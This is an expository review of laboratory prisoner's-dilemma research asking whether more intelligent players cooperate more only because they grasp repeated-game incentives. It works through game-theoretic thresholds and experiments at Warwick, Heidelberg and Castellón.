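# Intelligence and Cooperation When No Future Interaction Remains

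## The hypothesis and the game theory behind it

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by looking after their own interests, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so. Researchers have studied these dilemmas in laboratory games since 1950, and in recent decades some have also measured players' intelligence. When the same two people play repeated rounds together, players with higher intelligence scores tend to cooperate more. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) found this in groups of students sorted by test score, in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. A comparison of universities by the economist Garett Jones, cited by Collins (2013) in *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, also suggests this pattern.

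The conditional-reciprocity hypothesis is that more able players cooperate more only because they better understand the incentives of repeated play. They might instead cooperate more because they care more about their partners. Both motives lead to the same behaviour in the middle of a long game, but to different behaviour when two people meet only once or have reached their last round together.

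### A single round

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs used here, they earn the following points (the row player's come first):

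| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. In a one-shot game, played once with someone the player will not meet again, a player who cares only about their own points should defect, and doesn't need to predict the partner's choice or know the partner's payoffs to decide this. Yet two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by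 cooperating.

### When the game may go on

Now suppose that after each round there is a chance δ, the continuation probability, that the same two players meet for another. Defecting in one round can then reduce a player's payoff in later rounds, by an amount that depends on the partner's strategy. The simplest case is a strategy called Grim trigger, in which the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards.

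Against such a partner, a player who always cooperates earns R in this round, R in the next round if it happens, and so on:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects at once earns T, and then P for as long as the game lasts:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms leaves

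δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the extra payoff a player gets by betraying a cooperator instead of cooperating, and the denominator is how much the player's payoff then drops once the partner retaliates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.75, the cooperator can expect 12 points and the defector 8. At δ = 0.25, the cooperator can expect 4 and the defector about 5.3. Since δ stays the same, the calculation is the same in every round, so a player who has reason to cooperate in round one still has it in round twenty.

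Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but not certain. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. With these payoffs, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play Grim trigger or always defect needs a δ of 0.6 for cooperation to be worthwhile, because cooperating may earn 0 points in the first round. So understanding the incentives does not by itself lead to cooperation. Proto and colleagues link the two by assuming that players of every ability aim for an outcome that is efficient, simple and roughly equal, and that more able players are better at reaching it.

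### When the players know how long it will last

A fixed number of rounds changes the argument. In the last round of a ten-round game, there is no future cooperation to protect, so selfish players defect as they would in a one-shot game. In round nine, they know that both will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. If both players are rational, and each knows that the other is, and knows that the other knows it, they defect ten times and earn 10 points each, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them 30 each.

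People do not play like this. In early 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on the draft report, put this down partly to the difficulty of reasoning back through a hundred moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

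One explanation is that players are not very good at backward induction, in which case more able players should defect earlier. But the backward induction argument also depends on common knowledge of the number of rounds. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that even a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible. The explanation that matters most for the experiments is players' doubt about their partner.

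### A small doubt about the partner

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the fixed length and the selfish players and changed only what one player believes about the other. Ann is selfish, but her partner, Ben, assigns a small probability q to her being a reciprocator who can only play Tit for Tat. A Tit for Tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the round before.

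Suppose Ben has been cooperating and Ann defects. A Tit for Tat player would not have done that, so Ben now knows that she is selfish. Both then defect in every remaining round, by backward induction. Ann gains in one round but loses the benefits of mutual cooperation in all later rounds.

While Ben is still unsure, he has good reason to cooperate. He can cooperate until Ann first defects and then defect for good. If she is a reciprocator, he gets the cooperative payoff in every remaining round, and if she is not, he is betrayed at most once. On a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, betraying a cooperator is worth a and being betrayed is worth b, which is negative. With n rounds left, this plan is worth at least qn + b to Ben.

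Ann can benefit from Ben's hope by imitating a reciprocator. Kreps and colleagues show that keeping up the imitation is worth at least q(n − 2) + 4b − a to her, while dropping it earns her a at most. Imitation is therefore strictly better whenever

n > (2a − 4b + 2q) / q

On this scale the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become a = 2 and b = −0.5, and the right-hand side is 2 + 6/q. If Ben thinks there is a one in ten chance that Ann is a reciprocator, a purely selfish Ann is certain to imitate one as long as more than 62 rounds remain. This threshold does not depend on the total length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she would behave like a reciprocator for at least the first 938.

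Kreps and colleagues point out that the bound is loose. In one of their examples, a related bound allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although players should defect only in the last round. The original bound proves nothing about a ten-round laboratory game unless q is above three quarters, but the same mechanism can operate well outside the conditions the proof covers. The mechanism also works when Ben knows that Ann is selfish, provided Ann is not sure that he knows. Both then keep up the pretence because they both benefit. In another version, each player suspects that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. This can also sustain cooperation, but only if both players have this suspicion, and equilibria without cooperation remain.

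Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it seemed to predict behaviour well. The model does not determine whether more intelligent players will cooperate more or less in the middle of a game of known length. They may reason further back from the end and so defect earlier, or they may better understand the value of a reputation and so cooperate for longer. The model makes a definite prediction only for the last round, where a selfish player defects because a reputation is no longer useful.

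### Two reasons to return a favour

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, call cooperation strategic if only the prospect of future interaction motivates it. A player who cooperates non-strategically would do so, at least in some circumstances, even with no future interaction. Concern for the partner or a norm of fairness can produce this kind of cooperation.

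Conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if the partner does, can be of either kind. Ann returns Ben's cooperation to keep it coming, while someone else might return it because he thinks he owes it. An observer who watched Ann and this other person in round five of a long game could not tell which motive each had.

Players' behavior in the last round might not reveal whether their earlier cooperation was sincere or strategic. Cooperation usually drops sharply at the end of a repeated game, but the drop may not come entirely from strategic players who no longer benefit from cooperating. A sincere conditional cooperator who expects the partner to defect in the last round will defect too. When both players choose at the same time, it is impossible to separate a player's motive from what that player expects the partner to do.

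Letting one player move after seeing what the other has done solves this problem. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. One could help today and hope for help tomorrow, but the farmer who has already received help has nothing to gain by returning it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Ghidoni and Suetens, in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, note that moving in turn does not change the condition for sustaining cooperation but removes the second mover's uncertainty about the partner's move. A second mover who sees cooperation, knows there will be no further interaction and still cooperates must have some motive other than future gain.

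Reuben and Suetens designed their experiment around this point. Second movers stated in advance what they would do in four cases: the partner cooperates or defects, and the game continues or ends. The payoffs of 33, 22, 15 and 10 put the threshold for δ at 0.61, and the experimenters set δ just below it, at 0.60. Of the second movers' strategies, 44% were to defect in every case, 33% were to return cooperation only if the game continued, and 6% were to return cooperation whether or not it continued. Less than 5% were to cooperate unconditionally. Returning cooperation only if the game continued accounted for 64% of all conditional cooperation. These figures come from thirty second movers who played the repeated game once, so the small percentages represent very few people. The experiment did not measure intelligence either, but its design provides the test that the hypothesis needs. In *Instrumental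 Reciprocity as an Error* (2018), Reuben and Suetens later used the term instrumental reciprocity for repaying cooperation only if there is a future.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If more able players cooperate more only because they see what a continuing relationship is worth, four things should follow.

- The gap in cooperation between more and less able players shrinks as δ falls.
- In one-shot games the gap is zero or negative.
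- In the last round of a game of known length the gap is zero or negative.
- An able second mover does not repay cooperation when nothing follows.

Why might the gap turn negative and not just vanish? Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, offer a model that makes this clear. A player estimates how much better cooperation pays than defection by mixing two things, a noisy reading of the game at hand and a default carried over from life outside the laboratory:

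estimate = λ × reading + (1 − λ) × default

More able players read the game with less noise and give that reading more weight (a higher λ), while less able players rely more on the default. If most people have learned from everyday life that cooperating benefits them, less able players will keep cooperating in games where it doesn't, and more able players will stop.

In a passage from their book *The Origin and Evolution of Cultures* that Collins reproduces, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson suspect that intelligence is more useful for defection than for cooperation, because defection requires trickery and deception. That would also make the gap negative in a one-shot game, but it is hard to reconcile with the positive gap in repeated games.

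### Three rival explanations

The obvious rival hypothesis is that more able people care more about others. In *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*, Jones argues that they do, and that they are also more patient and more perceptive. His evidence shows how hard the motives are to separate. In a German experiment he describes, players contributed to a pot that doubled only if it reached a certain size, and those with higher scores contributed more. Jones concedes that they may have been kind, or may have calculated that their money had a decent chance of bringing the pot to that size.

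If concern for the partner explains the gap, the gap should persist in one-shot games, and able second movers should repay cooperation when nothing follows. But such repayment requires strong concern. Suppose a player counts each of the partner's points as worth w of their own. Repaying a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w and betraying one is worth 5, so the player repays only if w is at least two thirds. A player with a w of 0.2 would still betray in a one-shot game. In a continuing game against Grim trigger, however, that player's threshold for cooperating is about 0.37, compared with 0.5 for a player with no concern. Slightly kinder players could therefore cooperate more than others in repeated games but not in one-shot games, as the conditional-reciprocity hypothesis predicts. In Reuben and Suetens's game, a second mover would have needed a w of about 0.92 to repay in the last round. A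 zero gap in such a test is evidence against strong concern but does not rule out mild concern.

Another possibility is that more able players make fewer errors in carrying out a plan. Proto and colleagues connect this to a psychological finding called goal neglect. In one task, people read out letters from one side of a display until a sign tells them to switch sides. Those with lower scores tend to miss the switch, even though they can state the rule. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the plan is to keep cooperating, and each round offers 5 points for departing from it. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) found that scores on the Raven test, a non-verbal test of reasoning with abstract patterns, did not predict cooperation in the first round, but a difference appeared as the session went on. This fits the error explanation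 better than the idea that more able players fully understood the incentives from the start, though players could also have been learning the incentives as they played.

The remaining rival explanation is that more intelligent players predict their partners better. Jones reports that people with higher intelligence scores do better in a game where winning depends on guessing what others will guess. A conditional cooperator who correctly predicts that the partner will cooperate reaches mutual cooperation more often. Under this explanation, the effect of intelligence should depend on the partner, and Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that more able players trust a partner less when they know the partner is less able.

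The table sets out the gap that each explanation would lead one to expect, taking concern in its strong form.

| Situation | Grasp of incentives | Concern for others | Fewer errors | Prediction of partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ falls | Shrinks, may reverse | Persists | Shrinks, since always defecting is easy to carry out | Depends on the partner |
| One-shot game, simultaneous choices | Zero or negative | Positive | Zero or negative | Either sign, among conditional cooperators |
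| Last round, simultaneous choices | Zero or negative | Positive, unless players expect defection | Zero or negative | Negative if partners are about to defect |
| Second mover after cooperation, nothing follows | Zero or negative | Positive | Zero or negative | Zero |

The second mover's choice best isolates concern, because the second mover has no partner's move left to predict and no plan to keep track of. None of the four situations cleanly separates a better grasp of the incentives from fewer errors. Telling these apart requires looking at when the gap appears and which mistakes less able players make.

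Duffy and colleagues partly did this by removing the human partner. Their subjects played 24 repeated games against a computer that they knew to play Grim trigger, with six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at the lowest δ to 76% at the highest. Subjects who did better on a cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong, responded more strongly to δ. Kindness towards a computer can hardly explain that, and neither can skill in predicting its moves, since every subject knew its strategy.

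Errors also mattered. Just over half of the subjects returned to cooperating after defecting at least once, which never pays against a partner who does not forgive, and subjects with lower scores were more likely to do so. Subjects with higher scores were more likely to defect after a run of cooperation, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end. Proto and colleagues had counted defection straight after mutual cooperation as an error in carrying out a plan, but here it looks more like an attempt to be the one who defects last. Because δ was constant, each round reached had the same chance of being the last, so above the threshold the attempt lost money on average.

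## Groups sorted by intelligence in games with a longer or shorter expected future

The subjects of Duffy and colleagues knew exactly how the computer would respond to a defection, whereas two people playing each other have to guess. Proto and colleagues studied the more ordinary case of people playing each other, at the University of Warwick. They published their first working paper on the experiments in 2014 and the final article in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019. The conditional-reciprocity hypothesis depends heavily on what happened when they shortened the expected length of the games, which their working papers describe differently.

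### Sorting the students

On the first day, each student took a Raven test of 30 problems, with at most 30 seconds for each. Each problem shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the student picks the missing pattern from eight options. To limit the effect of differences in motivation, the experimenters paid £1 for every correct answer among three randomly chosen problems. They never called it an intelligence test. After a day's break, students who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. In nearly all sessions, the experimenters did not tell them why. When the experimenters later asked about 100 students how they thought the groups were formed, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

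*Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2015) describes the first eight sessions in detail. The 66 students in the high-scoring groups had solved 20.1 problems on average, and the 64 in the low-scoring groups had solved 14.4. The two sets of students did not differ significantly in age, sex, personality or attitude to risk. All came from the Warwick laboratory's pool of volunteers, so "low-scoring" only means scoring lower than other Warwick students.

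On the second day they played a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **Player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

After each round, a random draw decided whether the same two players would play another round. When a game ended, each student got a new anonymous partner from the same group. Sessions lasted 30 or 45 minutes, enough for about twenty to thirty games.

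In this game, defecting against a cooperator earns only 2 points more than cooperating, but cooperating with a defector earns 13 points less than defecting. A selfish player's main reason to defect is therefore fear that the partner will defect, since exploiting a cooperative partner gains little.

### Games of four rounds on average

With δ at 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Their cooperation rates then diverged, until the high-scoring groups cooperated in 80 to 90% of their choices and the low-scoring groups in about 40%.

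The experimenters inferred the students' strategies by estimating which mix of six common strategies best fitted their choices, allowing for occasional slips. In the first five games, about 34% of the students in both kinds of group seemed to be playing always defect. By the last five games, this share had fallen to 4% in the high-scoring groups. In the low-scoring groups, which learned to defect rather than to cooperate, it had risen to 51% (44% in the 2017 version of the analysis). Most of the other students played Tit for Tat or Grim trigger.

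Some of the difference comes from experience. The high-scoring groups chose faster and played 116 rounds on average, compared with 83 for the low-scoring groups. But when Proto and colleagues compared students who had played a similar number of rounds, 21% of those in the high-scoring groups were always defecting, against 43% in the low-scoring groups.

Cooperation also depended on who else was in a student's group. In another treatment, the experimenters did not sort the students, and cooperation rose over the session among both high and low scorers. Over the first twelve games, cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the low-scoring groups than in these mixed groups. Being placed in a low-scoring group lowered the earnings of a student with a given test score by about 3 points per round. The low scorers' difficulty in cooperating was therefore not a fixed inability.

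Greater concern for their partners does not seem to explain why the high scorers cooperated more. After the games, the experimenters asked students whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, and the high-scoring and low-scoring groups gave similar answers. People are not always reliable about their own motives, but a further treatment supports the same conclusion. Proto and colleagues sorted other students by Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism, trust and willingness to cooperate. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, and the difference then mostly faded. If high scorers had cooperated because they were kinder, one would expect a gap at the start, but their advantage was absent then and grew with experience.

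### Small lapses and temptation

Lower-scoring students were more likely to defect immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues count this as an error because it is not worthwhile under any of the strategies they identified. They attribute it to goal neglect, which means failing to follow a plan one has chosen.

They arrived at this explanation after seeing the prisoner's dilemma results, so those results could not be an independent test of it. They therefore had new students play three other games, all with δ at 0.75.

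- In the stag hunt, each player earns 48 if both choose "stag". Choosing "hare" always earns 25, and choosing stag alone earns nothing.
- In the battle of the sexes, the players earn 48 and 25 if they coordinate on one of two outcomes, and nothing if they don't. Each prefers a different outcome, so the fair solution is to take turns.
- The third game, which the experimenters designed themselves, adds a compromise to the battle of the sexes. Both players can earn 48 in every round, but either can get 52 by breaking the compromise, which leaves the other with 12.

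Goal neglect should cause trouble only where breaking the agreement pays at once, which is true of the prisoner's dilemma and the compromise game.

| Game | Immediate result of breaking the agreement | How often players broke it | More often among lower scorers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gain of 2 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Gain of 4 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Loss of 23 | 0.8% | No clear difference |
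| Battle of the sexes | Loss of 25 or 48 | 1.9% | Weak evidence only |

The results fit the prediction well. In the stag hunt, both high-scoring and low-scoring groups soon cooperated at high rates and continued to do so. In the battle of the sexes, the two groups coordinated about equally often and earned about the same, but the high-scoring groups took turns more often, with a gap of more than 10 percentage points even late in the session. In the compromise game, the high-scoring groups did clearly better.

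These results count against the idea that more intelligent people are just better at coordinating, or more careful in general. They do not distinguish poor execution from a poor grasp of the incentives, because only the two games with a temptation require players to think about the future. A player who considers only the current round would still choose stag if they expected their partner to.

It is also unclear whether lapses this rare could produce a gap of 40 percentage points or more. If two cooperating players each lapse 2.5% of the time, the chance that a lapse disrupts a four-round game is only about 14%. Lower scorers lapsed more often than this, but most of the gap would still have to come from how players react to a lapse, both in the same game and with later partners.

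*Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2020) examined these reactions by repeating the experiment with 214 students in Heidelberg, about half in sorted groups and half in mixed ones. The high-scoring groups again approached full cooperation. This time the low-scoring groups also became more cooperative, but more slowly and to a lower level. Students were more likely to open with cooperation if their earlier partners had done so. After a round in which only their partner had defected, high scorers in mixed groups were less likely to cooperate than high scorers playing among themselves.

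Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes lose track of where they are in their plan. A Tit for Tat player may respond as if the partner had defected when the partner had cooperated. The population contains three strategies, always defect, Grim trigger and Tit for Tat, and the strategies that earn more become more common. Grim trigger and Tit for Tat earn the same against each other unless players make errors, because a mistake between two Grim trigger players does more lasting harm than one between two Tit for Tat players. As errors become more frequent, always defect takes over from a wider range of starting mixes, and Grim trigger becomes more common relative to Tit for Tat. If players made errors half the time, only always defect would survive. For nearly all the Heidelberg students, the estimated error rate was between 0 and 30%.

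In the model, one player's poor execution can change another player's strategy. A player who makes no errors may have good reason to be strict, or to stop cooperating, in a group where many others make errors.

### Games of two rounds on average

The treatment with δ at 0.5 tested whether high scorers cooperate regardless of the circumstances. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) reported that the groups did not differ at this lower δ. They concluded that cooperation by the more intelligent students was "payoff sensitive, thus not automatic".

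The 2015 draft repeats this conclusion in its abstract, but the results in the body are less clear. Sixty students took part, in four sessions. Cooperation declined in both the high-scoring and low-scoring sessions, apparently faster among the high scorers. In the two sessions where students did not know their scores, the low-scoring group cooperated in 16.3% of choices over the first 20 rounds and the high-scoring group in 11.9%, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the two sessions where students knew their scores, the difference was significant, at 29.9% for the low scorers and 16.9% for the high scorers. Proto and colleagues suggest that some low scorers kept cooperating after their partners had defected and were slow to learn that this achieved nothing.

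Taken at face value, these figures show the gap reversing, which the conditional-reciprocity hypothesis allows for. But there are only two comparisons, each between two groups of about fifteen students. One of the four sessions ended early because a student shouted "Lets Cooperate!" in the 24th round.

By the 2017 version, Proto and colleagues had run more sessions, and the reversal no longer appeared. In every low-scoring group, cooperation fell from about 50% to very little. In three of the four high-scoring groups it fell or stayed roughly flat, but in the fourth, session 7, it rose. The researchers treat session 7 as an anomaly, plot it separately, and conclude that cooperation was otherwise similarly low in both kinds of group.

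However, session 7 is one of the four high-scoring sessions, and nothing in the design distinguishes it from the others. The strategy estimates, which apparently include it, still show an advantage for the high scorers. In the last five games, 60% of students in the high-scoring groups were always defecting, compared with 77% in the low-scoring groups. The gap was 17 percentage points, down from 40 at δ = 0.75. So the advantage shrank when games got shorter, but the claim that it disappeared depends on leaving out session 7.

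### What δ = 0.5 tests

Players in a game with a δ of 0.5 can still expect future rounds. With these payoffs, a selfish player can profitably cooperate with a Grim trigger partner once δ reaches (50 − 48) / (50 − 25), or 0.08, which is far below 0.5.

A player who betrays a Grim trigger partner gains 2 points at once and then earns 25 instead of 48 in each later round, a loss of 23 per round. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), which is 3 when δ is 0.75 and 1 when δ is 0.5. The expected loss is therefore 69 points in the longer game and 23 in the shorter one, against a gain of 2 in both. A student who understood this and was sure of meeting a Grim trigger partner would cooperate in either game.

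What changes much more is how far a player needs to trust the partner. Let p be the chance that the partner plays Grim trigger, and suppose that the partner otherwise always defects. Cooperating first and then responding in kind costs 13 points in the first round if the partner turns out to be a defector. If the partner plays Grim trigger, the player is better off by 69 − 2 = 67 points at δ = 0.75, and by 23 − 2 = 21 points at δ = 0.5. Cooperation is worthwhile in the longer game if

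67p ≥ 13(1 − p)

which gives p ≥ 13/80, or about 0.16. In the shorter game the condition is p ≥ 13/34, or about 0.38.

| | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected further rounds | 3 | 1 |
| Immediate gain from betraying a Grim trigger partner | 2 | 2 |
| Expected later loss | 69 | 23 |
| First-round loss from trusting a defector | 13 | 13 |
| Chance of a cooperative partner needed | 16% | 38% |

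Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice when the two kinds of partner are equally likely. With these payoffs, cooperation is risk dominant when δ is at least 15/38, or about 0.39. Both values of δ in the experiment are above this threshold, though 0.5 is closer to it.

At δ = 0.5, about 23% of the students in the low-scoring groups were playing conditional strategies by the last five games, well short of the 38% needed for conditional cooperation to earn as much as defection. Always defecting earned about 27.9 points per round there, and cooperating conditionally would have earned 25.2. In the high-scoring groups the share was about 40%, almost exactly at the threshold, and the two choices earned nearly the same, 30.0 and 30.2. This share is an average over sessions that went in different directions, so any single session may not have been near the threshold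 at the end. But sessions that began near it could easily have ended up far apart, because a few early betrayals would make defecting the better choice and a few lucky pairings would favor cooperating. That is one possible explanation of session 7, and it doesn't require its students to have been unusual.

The treatment therefore rules out the idea that intelligent people cooperate automatically. It does not show what they do when cooperation cannot benefit them later, because that would require δ to be below 0.08, or zero.

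A decline in cooperation at δ = 0.5 also doesn't rule out mild concern for the partner. At that δ, a player who values each of the partner's points a tenth as much as their own needs a 28% chance of a cooperative partner in order to cooperate, compared with 38% for a purely selfish player. In the low-scoring groups, where the chance was about 23%, both would defect. The decline can therefore come from people who would have been willing to repay a partner they trusted.

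### Understanding or execution?

Proto and colleagues explain the gap in cooperation mainly by execution, with high scorers sticking more consistently to their plans. Their own strategy estimates from δ = 0.75 suggest that execution explains only part of it. In the last five games, students in the high-scoring groups followed their estimated strategy in about 96% of choices, and students in the low-scoring groups in about 92%. In the first five games, the figures were 87% and 83%. The difference in consistency stayed at about 4 percentage points, while the difference in the share of students who always defected grew from almost nothing to 47 points. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the low-scoring groups executed their strategies, because half of those students were always defecting, which is the easiest strategy to carry out. Even so, most of the gap in cooperation at the end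 came from the strategies students had settled on.

Many of the low scorers had settled on a poor strategy, always defecting. At δ = 0.75, more than half of the people in their groups were still willing to cooperate, far above the 16% needed for conditional cooperation to earn more. If nobody made mistakes, cooperating conditionally would have earned them about 36.4 points per round, and always defecting 29.0. If everyone makes mistakes in 8% of choices and the conditional cooperators all play Grim trigger, the difference falls from about 7 points to about 3. Other people's mistakes therefore gave these students some reason to distrust their partners, but probably not enough to justify always defecting. They may not have known this, since each student saw only their own games and could not work out how common each strategy was in the group.

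Defection after mutual cooperation may also be deliberate rather than a lapse. If it were a lapse, one would expect conscientious people to do it less. Subjects who scored higher on Conscientiousness, the personality trait that covers diligence and self-discipline, made fewer errors in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, subjects with higher test scores apparently defected on purpose because they wanted to do so before the game ended. That motive makes less sense at Warwick, where the defector stood to gain 2 points and lose 69, but a student who had not worked this out could still have defected deliberately.

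Proto and colleagues also found that at δ = 0.75, students in the high-scoring groups took about two seconds longer to defect than to cooperate, whereas in the low-scoring groups the two choices took about the same time. At δ = 0.5, the high scorers did not show this difference. The researchers infer that cooperation had become the high scorers' default in the longer games, and that these students defected only after some thought. Such a default might carry over into situations where cooperation no longer benefits them, but these students had acquired it within an hour and only in the games that rewarded it.

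A better grasp of the incentives explains more of the evidence than execution does, if that means learning from experience, since the high scorers had no advantage in the first games. They seem to have learned faster which strategies worked in their group, and their more consistent play then gave their partners less reason to stop cooperating.

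## The same students in one-shot and ten-round games

Proto and colleagues made further rounds less likely but never ruled them out, and they used different students for the longer and shorter games. In December 2014, economists at Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, Spain, had the same students play prisoner's dilemmas both once with each partner and for ten rounds with one partner. Students with higher reasoning scores cooperated less than others in the one-shot games, but at first cooperated somewhat more in the ten-round games.

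### Sorting by reasoning and generosity

In a first session, 178 students took the abstract reasoning part of the Differential Aptitude Test, which is similar to the Raven test. It has 40 multiple-choice problems and a 20-minute limit, and students earned €0.25 for each correct answer. The average score was 23.9, almost the same as for Spaniards of a similar age.

The students then played a dictator game. One person, the sender, gets €10 and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. Everyone chose an amount as sender before a random draw assigned the roles. A selfish sender would give nothing, so researchers use the gift as a measure of concern for others. Other experiments have linked giving in this game to charitable donations and to returning misdirected letters. About 80% of the Castellón students gave something, and the median gift was €1.40.

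In the dictator game, students with higher reasoning scores gave slightly less. The correlation is weak (−0.17), but it runs counter to Jones's claim that more intelligent people are nicer.

Sixteen students did not come to the second session. The experimenters divided the other 162 at the median of both measures, which produced four groups:

| Group | Students | Average reasoning score | Average gift |
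|---|---|---|---|
| Less generous, lower-scoring | 42 | 18.7 | €0.45 |
| Less generous, higher-scoring | 46 | 29.7 | €0.43 |
| More generous, lower-scoring | 42 | 18.6 | €4.15 |
| More generous, higher-scoring | 32 | 29.1 | €3.52 |

Each group played in two sessions of its own, and the students did not know that anyone had sorted them.

### Ten one-shot games, then three long ones

Each student first played ten one-shot games, with a new random draw of partners each time. Three games of exactly ten rounds followed, each with a different partner. The one-shot payoffs, in euros, were:

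| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 20, 20 | 0, 28 |
| **Player defects** | 28, 0 | 10, 10 |

In the ten-round games every payoff was a tenth of this, so ten rounds of mutual cooperation earned as much as mutual cooperation in a single one-shot game. At the end, the experimenters paid each student for one of the four tasks, chosen at random. If it was the one-shot task, only one of its ten games counted.

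A selfish player has good reason to behave differently in the two settings. In a one-shot game, defecting earns €8 more against a cooperator and €10 more against a defector. In a ten-round game, the player could always defect, or could cooperate as long as the partner does and then defect in the last round. Against a Grim trigger partner, cooperating until the last round earns €20.80 and always defecting earns €11.80. Against a partner who always defects, the same strategies earn €9 and €10. Cooperating until the last round therefore earns more on average if the chance of meeting a Grim trigger partner is above one in ten.

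Before every round, students also guessed whether their partner would cooperate and estimated what percentage of players would. They earned up to €2 for accurate answers in a one-shot game and up to €0.20 in each round of a longer game.

### The change of sign

The experimenters used logistic regression to estimate how a student's reasoning score related to cooperation, holding constant the dictator-game gift, sex, the round number and beliefs. The coefficients describe changes in the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. Multiplying the reasoning-score coefficient by ten and raising e to that power gives the factor by which the odds differ for a student with ten more correct answers. In the one-shot games, this factor is e^(−0.9), or about 0.41.

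| Task | Coefficient per correct answer | Odds of cooperating with ten more correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot games | −0.09 | Multiplied by 0.41 |
| First ten-round game | +0.06 | Multiplied by 1.82 |
| Second ten-round game | +0.04, not significant | Multiplied by 1.49 |
| Third ten-round game | 0.00, not significant | Unchanged |

The average higher-scoring student scored slightly more than ten points above the average lower-scoring student. If a student had a 30% chance of cooperating in a one-shot game, a similar student with ten more points would have about a 15% chance. In the first ten-round game, ten more points would raise a 50% chance of cooperating to about 65%.

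Generosity mattered only in the one-shot games, where each extra euro given in the dictator game multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.2. A 2016 experiment at the Kellogg School of Management produced a similar pattern. Its 168 participants played games with a δ of either 1/8 or 7/8. Those who had given something in a dictator game cooperated more than those who had given nothing, but only when δ was 1/8. Selfish and generous people apparently behave much alike in long games.

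Comparing the four Castellón groups confirms the negative effect of reasoning on cooperation in one-shot games. Higher scorers cooperated significantly less than lower scorers in the first game. Over all ten games, the odds of cooperating for higher scorers were about 0.22 times those for lower scorers among the less generous students, and about 0.25 times among the more generous. The effects of reasoning and altruism are roughly additive in log odds, although the experimenters describe their joint effect as non-linear. The generous higher scorers cooperated about as much as the less generous lower scorers.

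Three of the four groups, including the less generous lower scorers, cooperated significantly more at the start of the ten-round games than in the first one-shot game. The generous lower scorers were the exception. They had cooperated most in the one-shot games and so had less room to increase. The experimenters also conclude that higher scorers adapted to the kind of game while lower scorers behaved similarly in both, but this is only partly right, because the less generous lower scorers adapted too.

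### What the students expected of each other

Higher scorers expected less cooperation in the one-shot games. They also predicted their partners more accurately in the first four of these games and in the opening round of the first ten-round game. After that, accuracy did not differ systematically between groups, and in most rounds of the ten-round games more than 80% of each group's predictions were right.

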